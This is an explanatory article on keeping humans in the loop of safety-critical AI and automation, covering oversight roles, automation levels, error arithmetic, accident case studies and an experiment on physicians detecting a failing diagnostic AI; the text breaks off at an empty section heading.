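# Human Oversight of Safety-Critical AI: Why People Are Kept in the Loop, How Cost Wears Oversight Down, and Whether Black-Box Models Are Acceptable

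## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Human oversight of safety-critical AI means putting people in a position to notice and correct the failures of computer systems on which lives depend. Engineers practised it in aircraft, reactors and hospitals long before those systems used machine learning, and most people now call it keeping a "human in the loop". A hospital, a regulator and a software company can all promise this and have different jobs in mind. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes three origins of the phrase. In aviation, the person in the loop is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person provides labels and corrections that go back into training the model.

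### Hazard and risk

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, serious injury or major damage. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives a long list of them, including anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train control and the emergency shutdown systems of reactors. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as a blocked tube or a false sensor reading in a machine that delivers a drug. Risk combines how often the harm happens with how bad it is. In its simplest form it is a product:

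risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

If one fault harms a patient once in 10,000 days of use, with a severity of 100 on some agreed scale, and another does so once in 100 days with a severity of 1, multiplying probability by severity gives 0.01 for both. A hospital cannot decide from this arithmetic alone whether to treat the two faults alike, because the arithmetic does not determine how much risk people will accept. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that society accepts in a given context, and they count a system as safe when its risk is below that level. No system has zero risk. Commercial jets come close, with 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly once a day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

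A safeguard lowers the probability of harm, its severity, or both. A person at the controls can do either, by spotting a false reading before it causes harm or by stopping the machine early. But they can also lose track of the situation and do the wrong thing, so adding a human to a system adds hazards as well as removing them.

### The control loop

In an intensive care unit, an automated system can control a pump that gives a patient a drug to raise blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides such systems into a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. The sensor measures the patient's blood pressure. The algorithm compares the measurement with a target that a clinician has entered and computes a new infusion rate. The actuator, here the pump, delivers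 the drug at that rate. The drug changes the patient's blood pressure, which the sensor measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each action becomes the next input.

Things can go wrong at every step. Movement can corrupt the reading, a second drug can change how the patient responds to the first, and a delay between measurement and delivery can leave the algorithm using old data. Sometimes the sensor cannot measure the quantity that matters. Devices that give oxygen to newborns are meant to control oxygen in arterial blood, but they usually have to rely on a clip-on sensor that estimates it through the skin.

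A person can intervene at several points in this loop. A nurse can check the reading against a second instrument, choose the target, approve the computed rate, or take the pump offline. The loop's speed limits which of these roles are practical. Automated insulin systems for type 1 diabetes work on the same principle as the pump, and most of them adjust the dose about every five minutes, according to the US diabetes institute NIDDK, or about 288 times a day. A patient who had to approve every adjustment could not sleep, and the FDA describes these systems as working "with little or no input from the patient".

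### In, on and out of the loop

The usual vocabulary sorts these arrangements by what happens when the person does nothing.

With a human *in* the loop, the blood-pressure pump displays a proposed rate and switches to it only after the nurse presses a button. If the nurse is called away before pressing it, the pump continues at the old rate, which may not be safe for a patient whose pressure is falling.

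With a human *on* the loop, the pump changes the rate by itself while the nurse watches a screen and can stop the pump or set another rate. The new rate takes effect even if the nurse is called away.

With the human *out* of the loop, the pump changes the rate and either nobody is watching or nobody can step in before the drug takes effect.

An early statement of these three classes comes from the debate on weapons. In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, the campaign group Human Rights Watch defined out-of-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction". It warned that some weapons nominally have a person on the loop but are supervised so little that they should be classed as out-of-the-loop. Human Rights Watch (2013) repeated the point when it compared its terms with those of a Pentagon directive, and called both kinds of weapon "fully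 autonomous". The warning also applies to hospitals, where a nurse who nominally supervises too many pumps to answer any alarm in time is effectively out of the loop.

Some researchers would drop the loop metaphor altogether. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace it to early drawings by Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied remotely operated machines, in which a control loop of sensor, controller and actuator widens to include a person. In everyday speech, a colleague "kept in the loop" receives information and normally does nothing with it. Wilson and colleagues complain that companies slide from the control sense to the information sense, and they call this humanwashing, after greenwashing. They also point out that many AI systems that sort cases or recommend decisions have no return path, and therefore no loop. The objection is fair for software that ranks patients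 for treatment but much weaker for a pump or an autopilot. Asking what happens when the person does nothing works for both kinds of system.

### Gate and switch

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) define a human in the loop by the person's causal role rather than their position. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A mandatory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become, because the output cannot take effect without it.

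Baum and Laux argue that the gate is often not the stronger protection, even though nothing gets past it without a human act. The gate requires only that somebody acts. A nurse who presses "confirm" on every proposed rate without looking at the patient satisfies the definition, and the patient receives the same doses that an unattended pump would have given. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this kind of approval likely.

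Oversight in their sense asks for more. An overseer is a person who has systematic preparation for the job and is in a position to monitor the process consciously and to intervene, so that the risk falls substantially. The overseer also has more to work on than the single output. Someone outside the dosing process can correct the pump, the display, the nurse who approves the rates or the staffing of the ward. (The EU's laws reflect the difference: on Baum and Laux's reading, its data protection regulation asks whether a person was present, while its AI Act asks whether the person was effective.)

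The argument compares a corrective role done well with a formal sign-off done badly, and it rests on definitions, not trial evidence. A careful nurse who signs off on decisions will protect a patient better than a bored one watching a monitor. Baum and Laux concede this when they note that watching from outside demands sustained attention without the engagement of taking part. The corrective role can protect better than a formal sign-off, but whether it does depends on the preparation and attention of the person who holds it.

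Oversight also differs in when it happens. A nurse at the bedside who can stop an infusion while it is running works synchronously. A pharmacist who reads the pump's records every week works asynchronously and can protect only later patients. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) also worked asynchronously, reviewing records of students' chats with an AI and giving feedback on its answers. A hospital committee that sets a maximum rate before the pump runs, and revises it with experience, exercises anticipatory control. When a decision happens too fast for anyone to interrupt, such as emergency braking in a car, setting limits in advance is the only one of these methods that can affect the decision before it takes effect.

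One person may hold both roles. The nurse who must start the infusion is a gate for that decision and a switch for every automatic adjustment afterwards. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, because someone who helps to run a process loses some of the detachment needed to judge it. They mainly recommend adding a second overseer, elsewhere in the organisation, who reviews patterns across many decisions.

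In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) add a measure of how much the person contributes, based on an idea from computability theory. They treat the machine as a program that sometimes consults an outside source, the human, and ask whether the human's answer can change the result. In trivial monitoring it cannot, because the person may only accept the output or stop the process. In endpoint action, the machine offers several options and the person picks one. In involved interaction, the machine and the person pass the problem back and forth, with no fixed limit on exchanges. For the pump, trivial monitoring would involve a single proposed rate, endpoint action a menu of rates, and involved interaction a dialogue in which the nurse mentions a kidney problem and receives a new calculation.

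The two schemes classify the most common case differently. For Baum and Laux, a nurse who must approve or reject one proposed rate is *in* the loop, because nothing happens without the nurse's approval. For Chiodo and colleagues, the same nurse is *on* the loop, because the nurse can only stop the process and adds nothing to the calculation. Both descriptions are correct, and together they explain why this arrangement disappoints so often, since the nurse can block a dose but not improve it. The sections below follow Baum and Laux's usage, in which "in the loop" means that the output takes effect only after a person acts.

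### Levels of automation

Regulators need finer distinctions than whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. The classic scale, which Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels, from a human who does everything to a computer that acts alone and ignores the human. In a later version, the computer at level 5 acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux observe that the scale treats this change as one more increment, although the computer now acts if the human does nothing.

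The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a newer scale for machine learning in aviation, with three levels: assistance to humans, human-AI teaming and advanced automation. EASA divides each level in two and classifies a system by the function it performs and the authority the end user keeps. Authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. The user has full authority at both 1A and 1B, but a 1A system only supplies information, while a 1B system supports the choice of an action. The last column below illustrates the scheme with the pump.

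| Level | What the system does | User's authority | The pump at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full | Forecasts the patient's blood pressure |
| 1B | Helps the user to choose an action | Full | Displays a suggested rate, which the nurse sets by hand |
| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full | Changes the rate while the nurse can check and reverse every change |
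| 2B | Makes some decisions itself, with a shared picture of the situation | Partial | Divides the work with the nurse and reallocates it as conditions change |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human as safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Runs alone until an alarm brings in a remote nurse |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | Not applicable | Runs with no nurse involved |

In EASA's examples, software that suggests a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend is Level 1B. An automatic landing that the pilot can interrupt is 2A, and a virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a human pilot is 2B. At 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. EASA classifies a system by the highest level its full capability reaches, even if the crew uses less of that capability. The scale does not match the distinction between gate and switch exactly.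 Level 2A covers both a machine that carries out what the pilot has decided and one that decides by itself while the pilot monitors it, so one cannot tell from the label alone whether the machine will wait for the pilot.

The 2024 edition of EASA's guidance covered Levels 1 and 2 of its scale. A newer draft, opened for comment until August 12, 2026, adds Level 3, including operations in which the user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026).

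### Alignment as engineers use the word

Someone must also decide what the pump is supposed to do. Human-machine alignment is the match between what a machine does and what its designers, its operators and the people at risk intend. AI researchers mostly use "alignment" for the goals a model acquires in training, but in safety engineering the word covers the whole machine in use, and people compare its behaviour with their intentions at several points in its life. The traditional plan for doing this is the V-model, which goes down from requirements through design and back up through testing to operation. It is meant to expose errors early because, as the National Academies note, errors found late cost far more to fix.

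Engineers and clinicians first compare what the machine will do with what people intend when they write the requirements. For the pump, they must set a target range, a maximum rate and a safe response to a lost sensor. Differences between the machine's behavior and people's intentions often begin at this stage. For example, a doctor adjusts a drug after assessing the whole patient, while the device may use one measured number. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify such differences. Requirements for AI must be even more complete. *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025) points out that what is obvious to people is not necessarily obvious to an AI.

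Design review compares the planned machine with the requirements. The FDA guidance gives an example of a problem a reviewer should catch. Suppose a clinical study adjusted an infusion once an hour from a fixed table, and engineers then program the same table into a device that updates more often. The rules match the study, but the treatment has changed, so its safety needs to be examined again. A reviewer can find this by reading the rules. That is harder with a black-box model, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasoning they cannot follow. Many machine-learning models are black boxes because training stores knowledge in them implicitly, not as written rules (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023, *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*).

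AI now produces some of the design work as well, including analysis scripts and programs that generate mechanical parts. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) says that this changes who or what makes a deliverable but not the need for evidence. It proposes deciding, for each piece of work, how AI takes part and what evidence would make the result acceptable. Human review is the right check for some pieces but not all.

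Testing checks the built machine against its requirements, with simulated patients, sometimes animals, and the nurses who will use it, but it misses some mistakes. The FDA warns that errors in how people use automation are not always predictable before a device is used in realistic conditions, and it recommends that manufacturers collect data in clinical studies on how users respond to faults. The checking therefore has to continue once the machine is in use, and *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to the whole life of a system, from requirements to governance. If the weekly records show that nurses keep overriding the pump at night, somebody has to find out whether the nurses or the requirements are wrong.

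## Why do engineers want a person in the loop?

Engineers want a person in the loop first because people can act on facts that never reached the machine. A nurse who keeps overriding a drug pump at night, for example, may know that patients on that ward receive a second drug at ten o'clock, which nobody wrote into the requirements. Engineers also want a second safeguard that fails on different occasions from the first, someone to weigh one person's risk against another's, someone to answer for the outcome, and a source of corrections for the next design. These reasons do not all call for the same arrangement, and some are weaker than they seem.

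### What the designers did not foresee

Requirements are incomplete because the people who write them cannot list every situation in advance. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, process-safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) explain that chemical plant operators work from troubleshooting "guides" because engineers can rarely predict the state of the plant when someone has to act. The consultants also value the operator's ability to recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

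Machine-learning models can also fail when conditions differ from the examples they learned from. *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) lists a lack of awareness of changing context among their failures, along with vulnerability to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the model. A person may have information that the model lacks. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) describes a credit-scoring system that rejects an adult because somebody entered the wrong age, an error that anyone looking at the applicant's photograph might spot. In a dosing system, a similar error, such as a wrong body weight, could harm the patient.

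The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 is a hard case for this argument. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells it in a study of how people assign blame after accidents. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needs airspeed readings to work, disconnected and left the pilots in control. The aircraft had left its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work, and a human took over as the designers intended. One of the pilots pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew did not manage to lower the nose, which is the remedy for a stall, and the aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. When people take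 over only after automation stops working, they have to handle the most difficult situations with little practice.

### The arithmetic of a second check

An overseer can be useful without being better than the machine, as long as the two fail on different occasions. Suppose the machine makes a dangerous error with probability *p* on each decision, and the overseer misses a share *m* of those errors. (The catch rate is then 1 − *m*.) If the overseer's misses have nothing to do with the causes of the machine's errors, the probability that a dangerous error gets through is

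p × m

With p = 0.001 and m = 0.1, a mediocre checker who misses one error in ten still cuts uncaught errors tenfold, from one decision in 1,000 to one in 10,000.

That multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. If the pump's pressure sensor slips and the nurse's screen displays the same sensor, the pump and the nurse both see a healthy patient. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards at once. Let *b* be the share of the machine's errors whose cause also blinds the overseer. The overseer misses all of those and a share *m* of the rest, so the probability becomes

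p × (b + (1 − b) × m)

With b = 0.2, this is 0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.00028. Nearly three times as many errors get through as the simple product gives, so the overseer reduces errors by a factor of about 3.6 instead of 10.

The formula also shows which improvement would help more. Halving *m*, by finding a more attentive nurse, lowers the probability to 0.00024. Halving *b*, by giving the nurse a separate way to measure blood pressure, lowers it to 0.00019. Even a nurse who never missed an ordinary error would leave a probability of 0.0002, because attention doesn't help the nurse catch a false reading that looks right.

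Safety engineers in the fuel industry apply the same reasoning to people who check each other. After an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, a joint group of British regulators and companies wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009). The report tells analysts to ask why a checker would notice an error that the first person missed. If both rely on the same wrong information, "the check has no benefit". A checker may correctly confirm that a valve is closed without noticing that the first operator chose the wrong one. Checkers also tend to trust colleagues they know are experienced.

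The group adds that people who expect a check may take less care, so adding an overseer can raise *p*. If *p* doubled in the example above, the probability would be 0.00056, and the overseer would make the system less than twice as safe. *p* could also rise for a machine if its developers test it less because they rely on a person to catch what they missed.

### How much credit the standards give

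Companies that run hazardous plants have to estimate how often their operators will fail, and they often use layer-of-protection analysis to do it. An analyst estimates how often something will start to go wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. In an example from the Leadership Group, somebody performs a task every week and makes a particular error one time in a hundred, which gives 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 errors a year, or about one every two years. If an alarm then sounds and a different operator responds, failing one time in ten, the rate falls to 0.052 accidents a year, or about one every 19 years.

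One failure in ten is also the lowest failure rate that plants may normally assume. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, the Leadership Group allowed at most a tenfold risk reduction for an operator's response to an alarm from the plant's ordinary control system. Later guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (updated 2020), sets the same limit. A company that claims more than a tenfold reduction must treat the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together as a safety instrumented system and meet the standard's requirements for one. The Leadership Group also wanted a specialist to assess the human part of any such claim. It ruled out claims at safety integrity level 2, a risk reduction of more than a hundredfold, for any function that includes an operator's response.

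The credit is small partly because a response has several steps. The operator must observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan what to do and do it. If the four steps are equally reliable, each must succeed about 97.4% of the time for the whole response to succeed 90% of the time, even with a sensor and a valve that never fail. Diagnosis also takes time. Bridges and colleagues cite 1983 figures for nuclear control rooms that put the chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% after ten minutes and 99% after forty.

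Their method shows how easily a plant can lose the credit. It starts from an error rate of 0.0008, the lowest they consider possible, and multiplies it by penalties. An operator who meets or rehearses an alarm only once a year gets a penalty of about 27, which brings the rate to 0.022. A twelve-hour shift multiplies that by five, to 0.11, which is worse than one in ten, so the plant may claim nothing for the operator. They estimate that the best observed performance, with excellent control of fatigue, training, procedures and other factors, is about one failure in ten for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm, "or a little better". On these figures, the tenfold credit is close to what good plants achieve and includes little safety margin.

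Drill results look better than this. Operators at three companies responded correctly to all 98 test alarms within the time allowed. But the person running the test handed the operator a card describing the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether operators would notice the alarm themselves. Some alarms also had only five tests, and operators who fail one time in five would still pass all five about a third of the time.

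Operators get no credit in two other cases. The first is when they correct a problem that their own mistake started, since the fatigue or distraction behind the mistake may still be there. The second is when they have to diagnose a novel fault. Engineers want a person present because designers cannot foresee everything, yet they are right not to count on that person to handle an unforeseen fault. An operator may well save the plant, but nobody can say in advance how often that will happen, so an analyst has no probability to use in the risk calculation.

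Carmakers take the driver into account when they rate hazards. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, better known as ISO 26262, covers electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard for the severity of the harm, for exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters) and for controllability, which has four classes from C0 to C3. Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Kugler Maag, a consultancy, describes controllability as the extent to which the people in danger can avoid injury by reacting in time. The person who reacts is usually the driver, but a pedestrian who can jump clear also counts.

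If most drivers could steer against a fault, engineers can rate it below C3, the class for hazards that people cannot reliably control, and the electronics may then face less strict requirements. A C3 rating brings no such reduction. According to EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the standard always assigns C3 when there is no human driver, so a company that removes the driver has to make the machine itself safer to compensate.

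The classes refer to average drivers, so somebody has to decide what an average driver can do. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on the hazards of motors built into car wheels, describes controllability as a particular concern in quantifying risk. Car owners don't have yearly drills as plant operators do. This lack of training matters less in a conventional car, where the driver is already steering and watching the road, than in a car that drives itself most of the time, where the "average driver" in the analysis may be looking elsewhere.

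### When the intervention does the harm

The formula so far counts the errors that an overseer fails to stop, but not the ones that an overseer causes. Let *f* be the share of the machine's correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides, with harmful results. The probability of harm is then

p × (b + (1 − b) × m) + (1 − p) × f

In the worked example, the overseer's catches lower the probability of harm by 0.00072 per decision. If the overseer spoils more than about one correct output in 1,400, patients would be safer with the machine alone. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, so that p = 0.0001, the break-even point moves to about one in 14,000. The overseer is no worse than before, but has fewer errors to catch and just as many chances to spoil correct outputs.

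This calculation assumes that a wrong override does as much harm as a machine error, which will not always be true. An overseer who rarely intervenes will also have a very low *f*, though perhaps a high *m*. Still, the margin is small compared with human error rates. Bridges and colleagues put the lowest observed error rates for most tasks that follow a written procedure at about one mistake in 100 steps. Their penalties are discouraging for anyone whose job is to watch a screen. They multiply the error rate by five for a very simple, boring task that demands full attention for more than 45 minutes, and by twenty for extreme fatigue, such as a working day of more than 17 hours.

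The best-known harmful intervention took place in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As Elish recounts, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water to the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and the emergency systems started, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators saw from a reading that one tank was still full, concluded there was too much water, and switched off the pumps the automatic system had started. More than a third of the core melted. The journalist Mike Gray later said that without the operators' intervention "the plant would have saved itself".

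Nobody can rerun the accident to check Gray's claim, and the automatic system was not fully working. Two days earlier, a maintenance worker had left a valve closed that should have been open, which disabled some of the backup pipes. The automatic system also received the water level that mattered, but the control room had no direct display of it, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Their decision was reasonable given what they could see, so a better display would probably have improved *f* more than more careful operators would have.

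### Whose risk, and who answers for it?

Some decisions would remain difficult even if an AI system's predictions were perfect, because they help one group at the expense of another. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, studied such decisions with companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic control. When a power line is close to overloading, the grid's engineers can change which power stations supply it, draw on batteries or limit customers' consumption. They have to weigh both how likely an overload is and how bad it would be. A railway dispatcher who gives one train priority may delay others across the network. In some arrangements that railways are exploring, an AI system proposes schedules and a dispatcher checks them against operational priorities or facts that the system does not have.

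Rahwan doubts that putting an expert in the loop is enough for decisions of this kind. A pilot who supervises an autopilot can pursue a goal that everyone on board shares, landing safely. A self-driving car's software can shift risk between pedestrians and the passengers, who own the car or pay for the ride. Rahwan argues that society has to settle such trade-offs through its institutions and then check that the machines comply. This argument is persuasive for a rule that millions of cars will follow, but less so for a grid engineer who has minutes to act and learns that the cheapest cut would black out a clinic. Public rules can set the priorities, but someone still has to notice when a case is an exception.

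For Rahwan, the other function of the person in the loop is to be accountable. Someone who will bear the consequences of a mistake has a reason to prevent it, and there is no known way to punish an algorithm. The law often holds a person responsible too. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the autopilot does.

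The incentive works only if the person can affect the outcome. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a person responsible for a failure that he or she had limited control over. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish finds the pattern in news coverage of both accidents. Newspapers put "human error" in their headlines about Three Mile Island and mentioned poor control-room design only at the end of the article. After the Air France crash, American news outlets concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the speed sensors on this model of plane could ice up and had begun to replace them. Flight 447 still had the old ones. Certification rules also add to the problem. They count an autopilot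 as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that can have failed.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that the driver might face charges. Two months later, US accident investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly. The Volvo's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. The safety driver had glanced down before the crash. Elish objects that attention in such cases goes to the person nearest the accident and away from people who had as much control or more, though she does not claim that the operators are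 blameless.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, while its display showed that no dose had been delivered. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already worked out the cause. Her evidence is a handful of famous accidents and mostly American news coverage, so it shows that moral crumple zones exist, but not how common they are.

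Despite this criticism, a narrower form of the accountability argument still holds. It justifies holding someone responsible who had the power to prevent the failure, often a designer or a manager, but it is a poor reason to put an extra person at the controls. Rahwan allows for the accountable person to be a programmer who works on a vehicle for years.

### Learning from corrections

Overrides like those of the night nurses can show engineers what the requirements lack and can also train the machine directly. Mussi and colleagues describe a proposed AI assistant for power-grid engineers that would suggest ways to relieve overloaded lines and learn continuously from the engineers' responses. They say real examples of people and AI systems learning from each other remain limited.

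An assistant that learns from operators' corrections may also learn their mistakes, especially when the operators are exhausted. Attackers can exploit the learning process too. Manheim gives the example of a system that bans propaganda accounts and keeps learning from live data. An opponent could feed it messages that teach it to ban accounts of the opponent's choosing. Someone therefore has to review unusual data before the system learns from it. That reviewer can work days later, away from the controls, so the value of feedback does not by itself justify making every decision wait for a person.

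### Needed and impractical

Lawmakers often skip these distinctions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that more than forty US government policies require some human involvement in decisions by algorithms. They warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they see a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to supply the missing strength, as though the abilities of the two simply added up. Crootof and colleagues recommend deciding first what the person is for, since that changes what the job requires. A nurse whose role is to catch wrong doses needs an independent measurement and time to look at it, while a nurse who is accountable for the dose needs the authority to refuse it.

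Manheim argues that a human in the loop is critical for preventing well-known failures of machine learning but is not a practical solution, a problem that better job descriptions would not solve. Companies use machine learning largely because it is faster and often far cheaper than people. If every decision has to wait for a person, most of that advantage disappears, and a simpler program offering the person a fixed set of choices might do as well. If the system runs at full speed, the person cannot follow what it is doing. But the models still fail when the context changes, and someone has to notice those failures.

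The argument about speed is strongest for systems that act in fractions of a second. It is weak for a chemical plant where the operator has fifteen minutes to act, or a grid control room where engineers can calculate the last moment at which a decision will still take effect. The argument about cost applies to slow decisions too. Manheim also assumed, in 2018, that machines with a broad awareness of context were out of reach. Models have become much better at this since then, so engineers should now test how much a given system needs a person.

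His solution is to have people set the limits within which the machine may act, known as a safety envelope, rather than handle individual decisions. They would be called in when the system detects something unusual. The hospital committee that sets the pump's maximum rate already works roughly this way.

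## How well do people catch a machine's errors?

In the medical experiments where corrections could be counted, doctors corrected between about 40% and 67% of a machine's wrong outputs, well short of the 90% assumed in the drug-pump example. They also overruled a fair number of correct outputs. If a nurse catches 58% of a pump's errors, 42% still reach the patient, so the nurse makes the pump about 2.4 times safer at best.

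### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 48 physicians classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, each with a recommendation from an AI system. They told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but had edited its recommendations so that nine of the first ten were right, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten sounds, the screen also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that the system had broken.

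With the AI's recommendations, the physicians classified 81.5% of the sounds correctly in the first block of ten and 58.3% in the last. Half of the physicians answered before seeing each recommendation, and those first answers were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so the sounds were not getting harder. Yet only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. The number rose to 18 when the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system.

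The last block measures the catch rate directly, because every AI recommendation in it was wrong and so every correct answer was a catch. Physicians caught 58% of the errors. There were only two possible answers, so they would have caught about 50% by ignoring the AI and tossing a coin.

In the first block, the physicians had the opposite problem of rejecting correct advice. They averaged 81.5%, when accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. The AI made one mistake in this block, so the physicians rejected between 9.5% of its correct recommendations, if nobody caught the mistake, and 21%, if everybody did.

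Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard while the AI was working well. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians who had not yet seen its advice, so they missed the second. Adding a person can thus lower the accuracy of a good AI, and adding a bad AI can lower the accuracy of a person. The researchers cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, for both patterns.

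The experiment required one group of physicians to answer before seeing the machine's recommendation. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing because it makes people form their own view first, and the researchers expected it to help. The two groups did about equally well over the whole experiment. In the last block, the final answers of physicians who decided first were 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation at the start. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, that gap is less than two standard errors, so it is only weak evidence that deciding first does harm.

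Why did so few of them notice? Part of the answer is that a disagreement does not show who is wrong. Let *q* be the physician's accuracy without help and *r* the AI's, and suppose that they make their mistakes on different sounds, independently of each other. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, which happens with probability

q × (1 − r) + (1 − q) × r

If the physician is right 75% of the time and the AI 90%, they disagree on 30% of the sounds. If the AI drops to 60%, they disagree on 45%. The AI now makes four times as many errors, but in a block of ten sounds the physician sees only one or two more disagreements and has to decide which of them is wrong. Missing the AI's errors is harder to excuse in the last block, where the same physician would disagree with the AI about 75% of the time. The published procedure mentions no feedback on the answers, so the physicians could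 rely only on their own hearing.

Many physicians seem to have blamed themselves. In the group that decided first, confidence in the initial answers fell from block to block, although those answers stayed just as accurate. Trust in the AI fell more slowly, from an average of 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

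Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no measurable difference to the results. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which hurt performance more. A doctor in a clinic would also have the patient's history and vital signs, which would make some errors easier to catch, but would rarely have the quiet room and unlimited replays that participants had.

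### The job that automation leaves

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people are bad at monitoring automation. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks that they could not automate, which usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. A person who no longer runs a process loses track of its state and gets out of practice, and so performs poorly when the automation fails. Engineers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge drew her examples from chemical plants and cockpits, and she based her argument on earlier studies, not her own experiment.

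Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies that Mackworth published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A plant therefore needs an alarm that sounds when something goes wrong. But someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working, and an operator cannot watch the alarm for hours any more than the process itself. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

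The half-hour limit applies to screens where almost nothing happens. A surgeon is constantly occupied, and so is a doctor who classifies one heart sound after another. The limit is more relevant to a nurse who supervises pumps that adjust themselves, or to the safety driver in a self-driving car.

A control loop can also hide a fault while it develops. Suppose the line that carries a drug to a patient has a slow leak. As the patient's blood pressure starts to fall, the pump raises the rate to compensate, and the screen continues to show a normal pressure. The nurse sees nothing wrong until the pump reaches its maximum rate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automation to monitor for unusual changes in what it controls, and she wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

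An operator who notices an error in time still needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process. An operator who answers an alarm at an automated plant has had no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

### Errors too rare to look for

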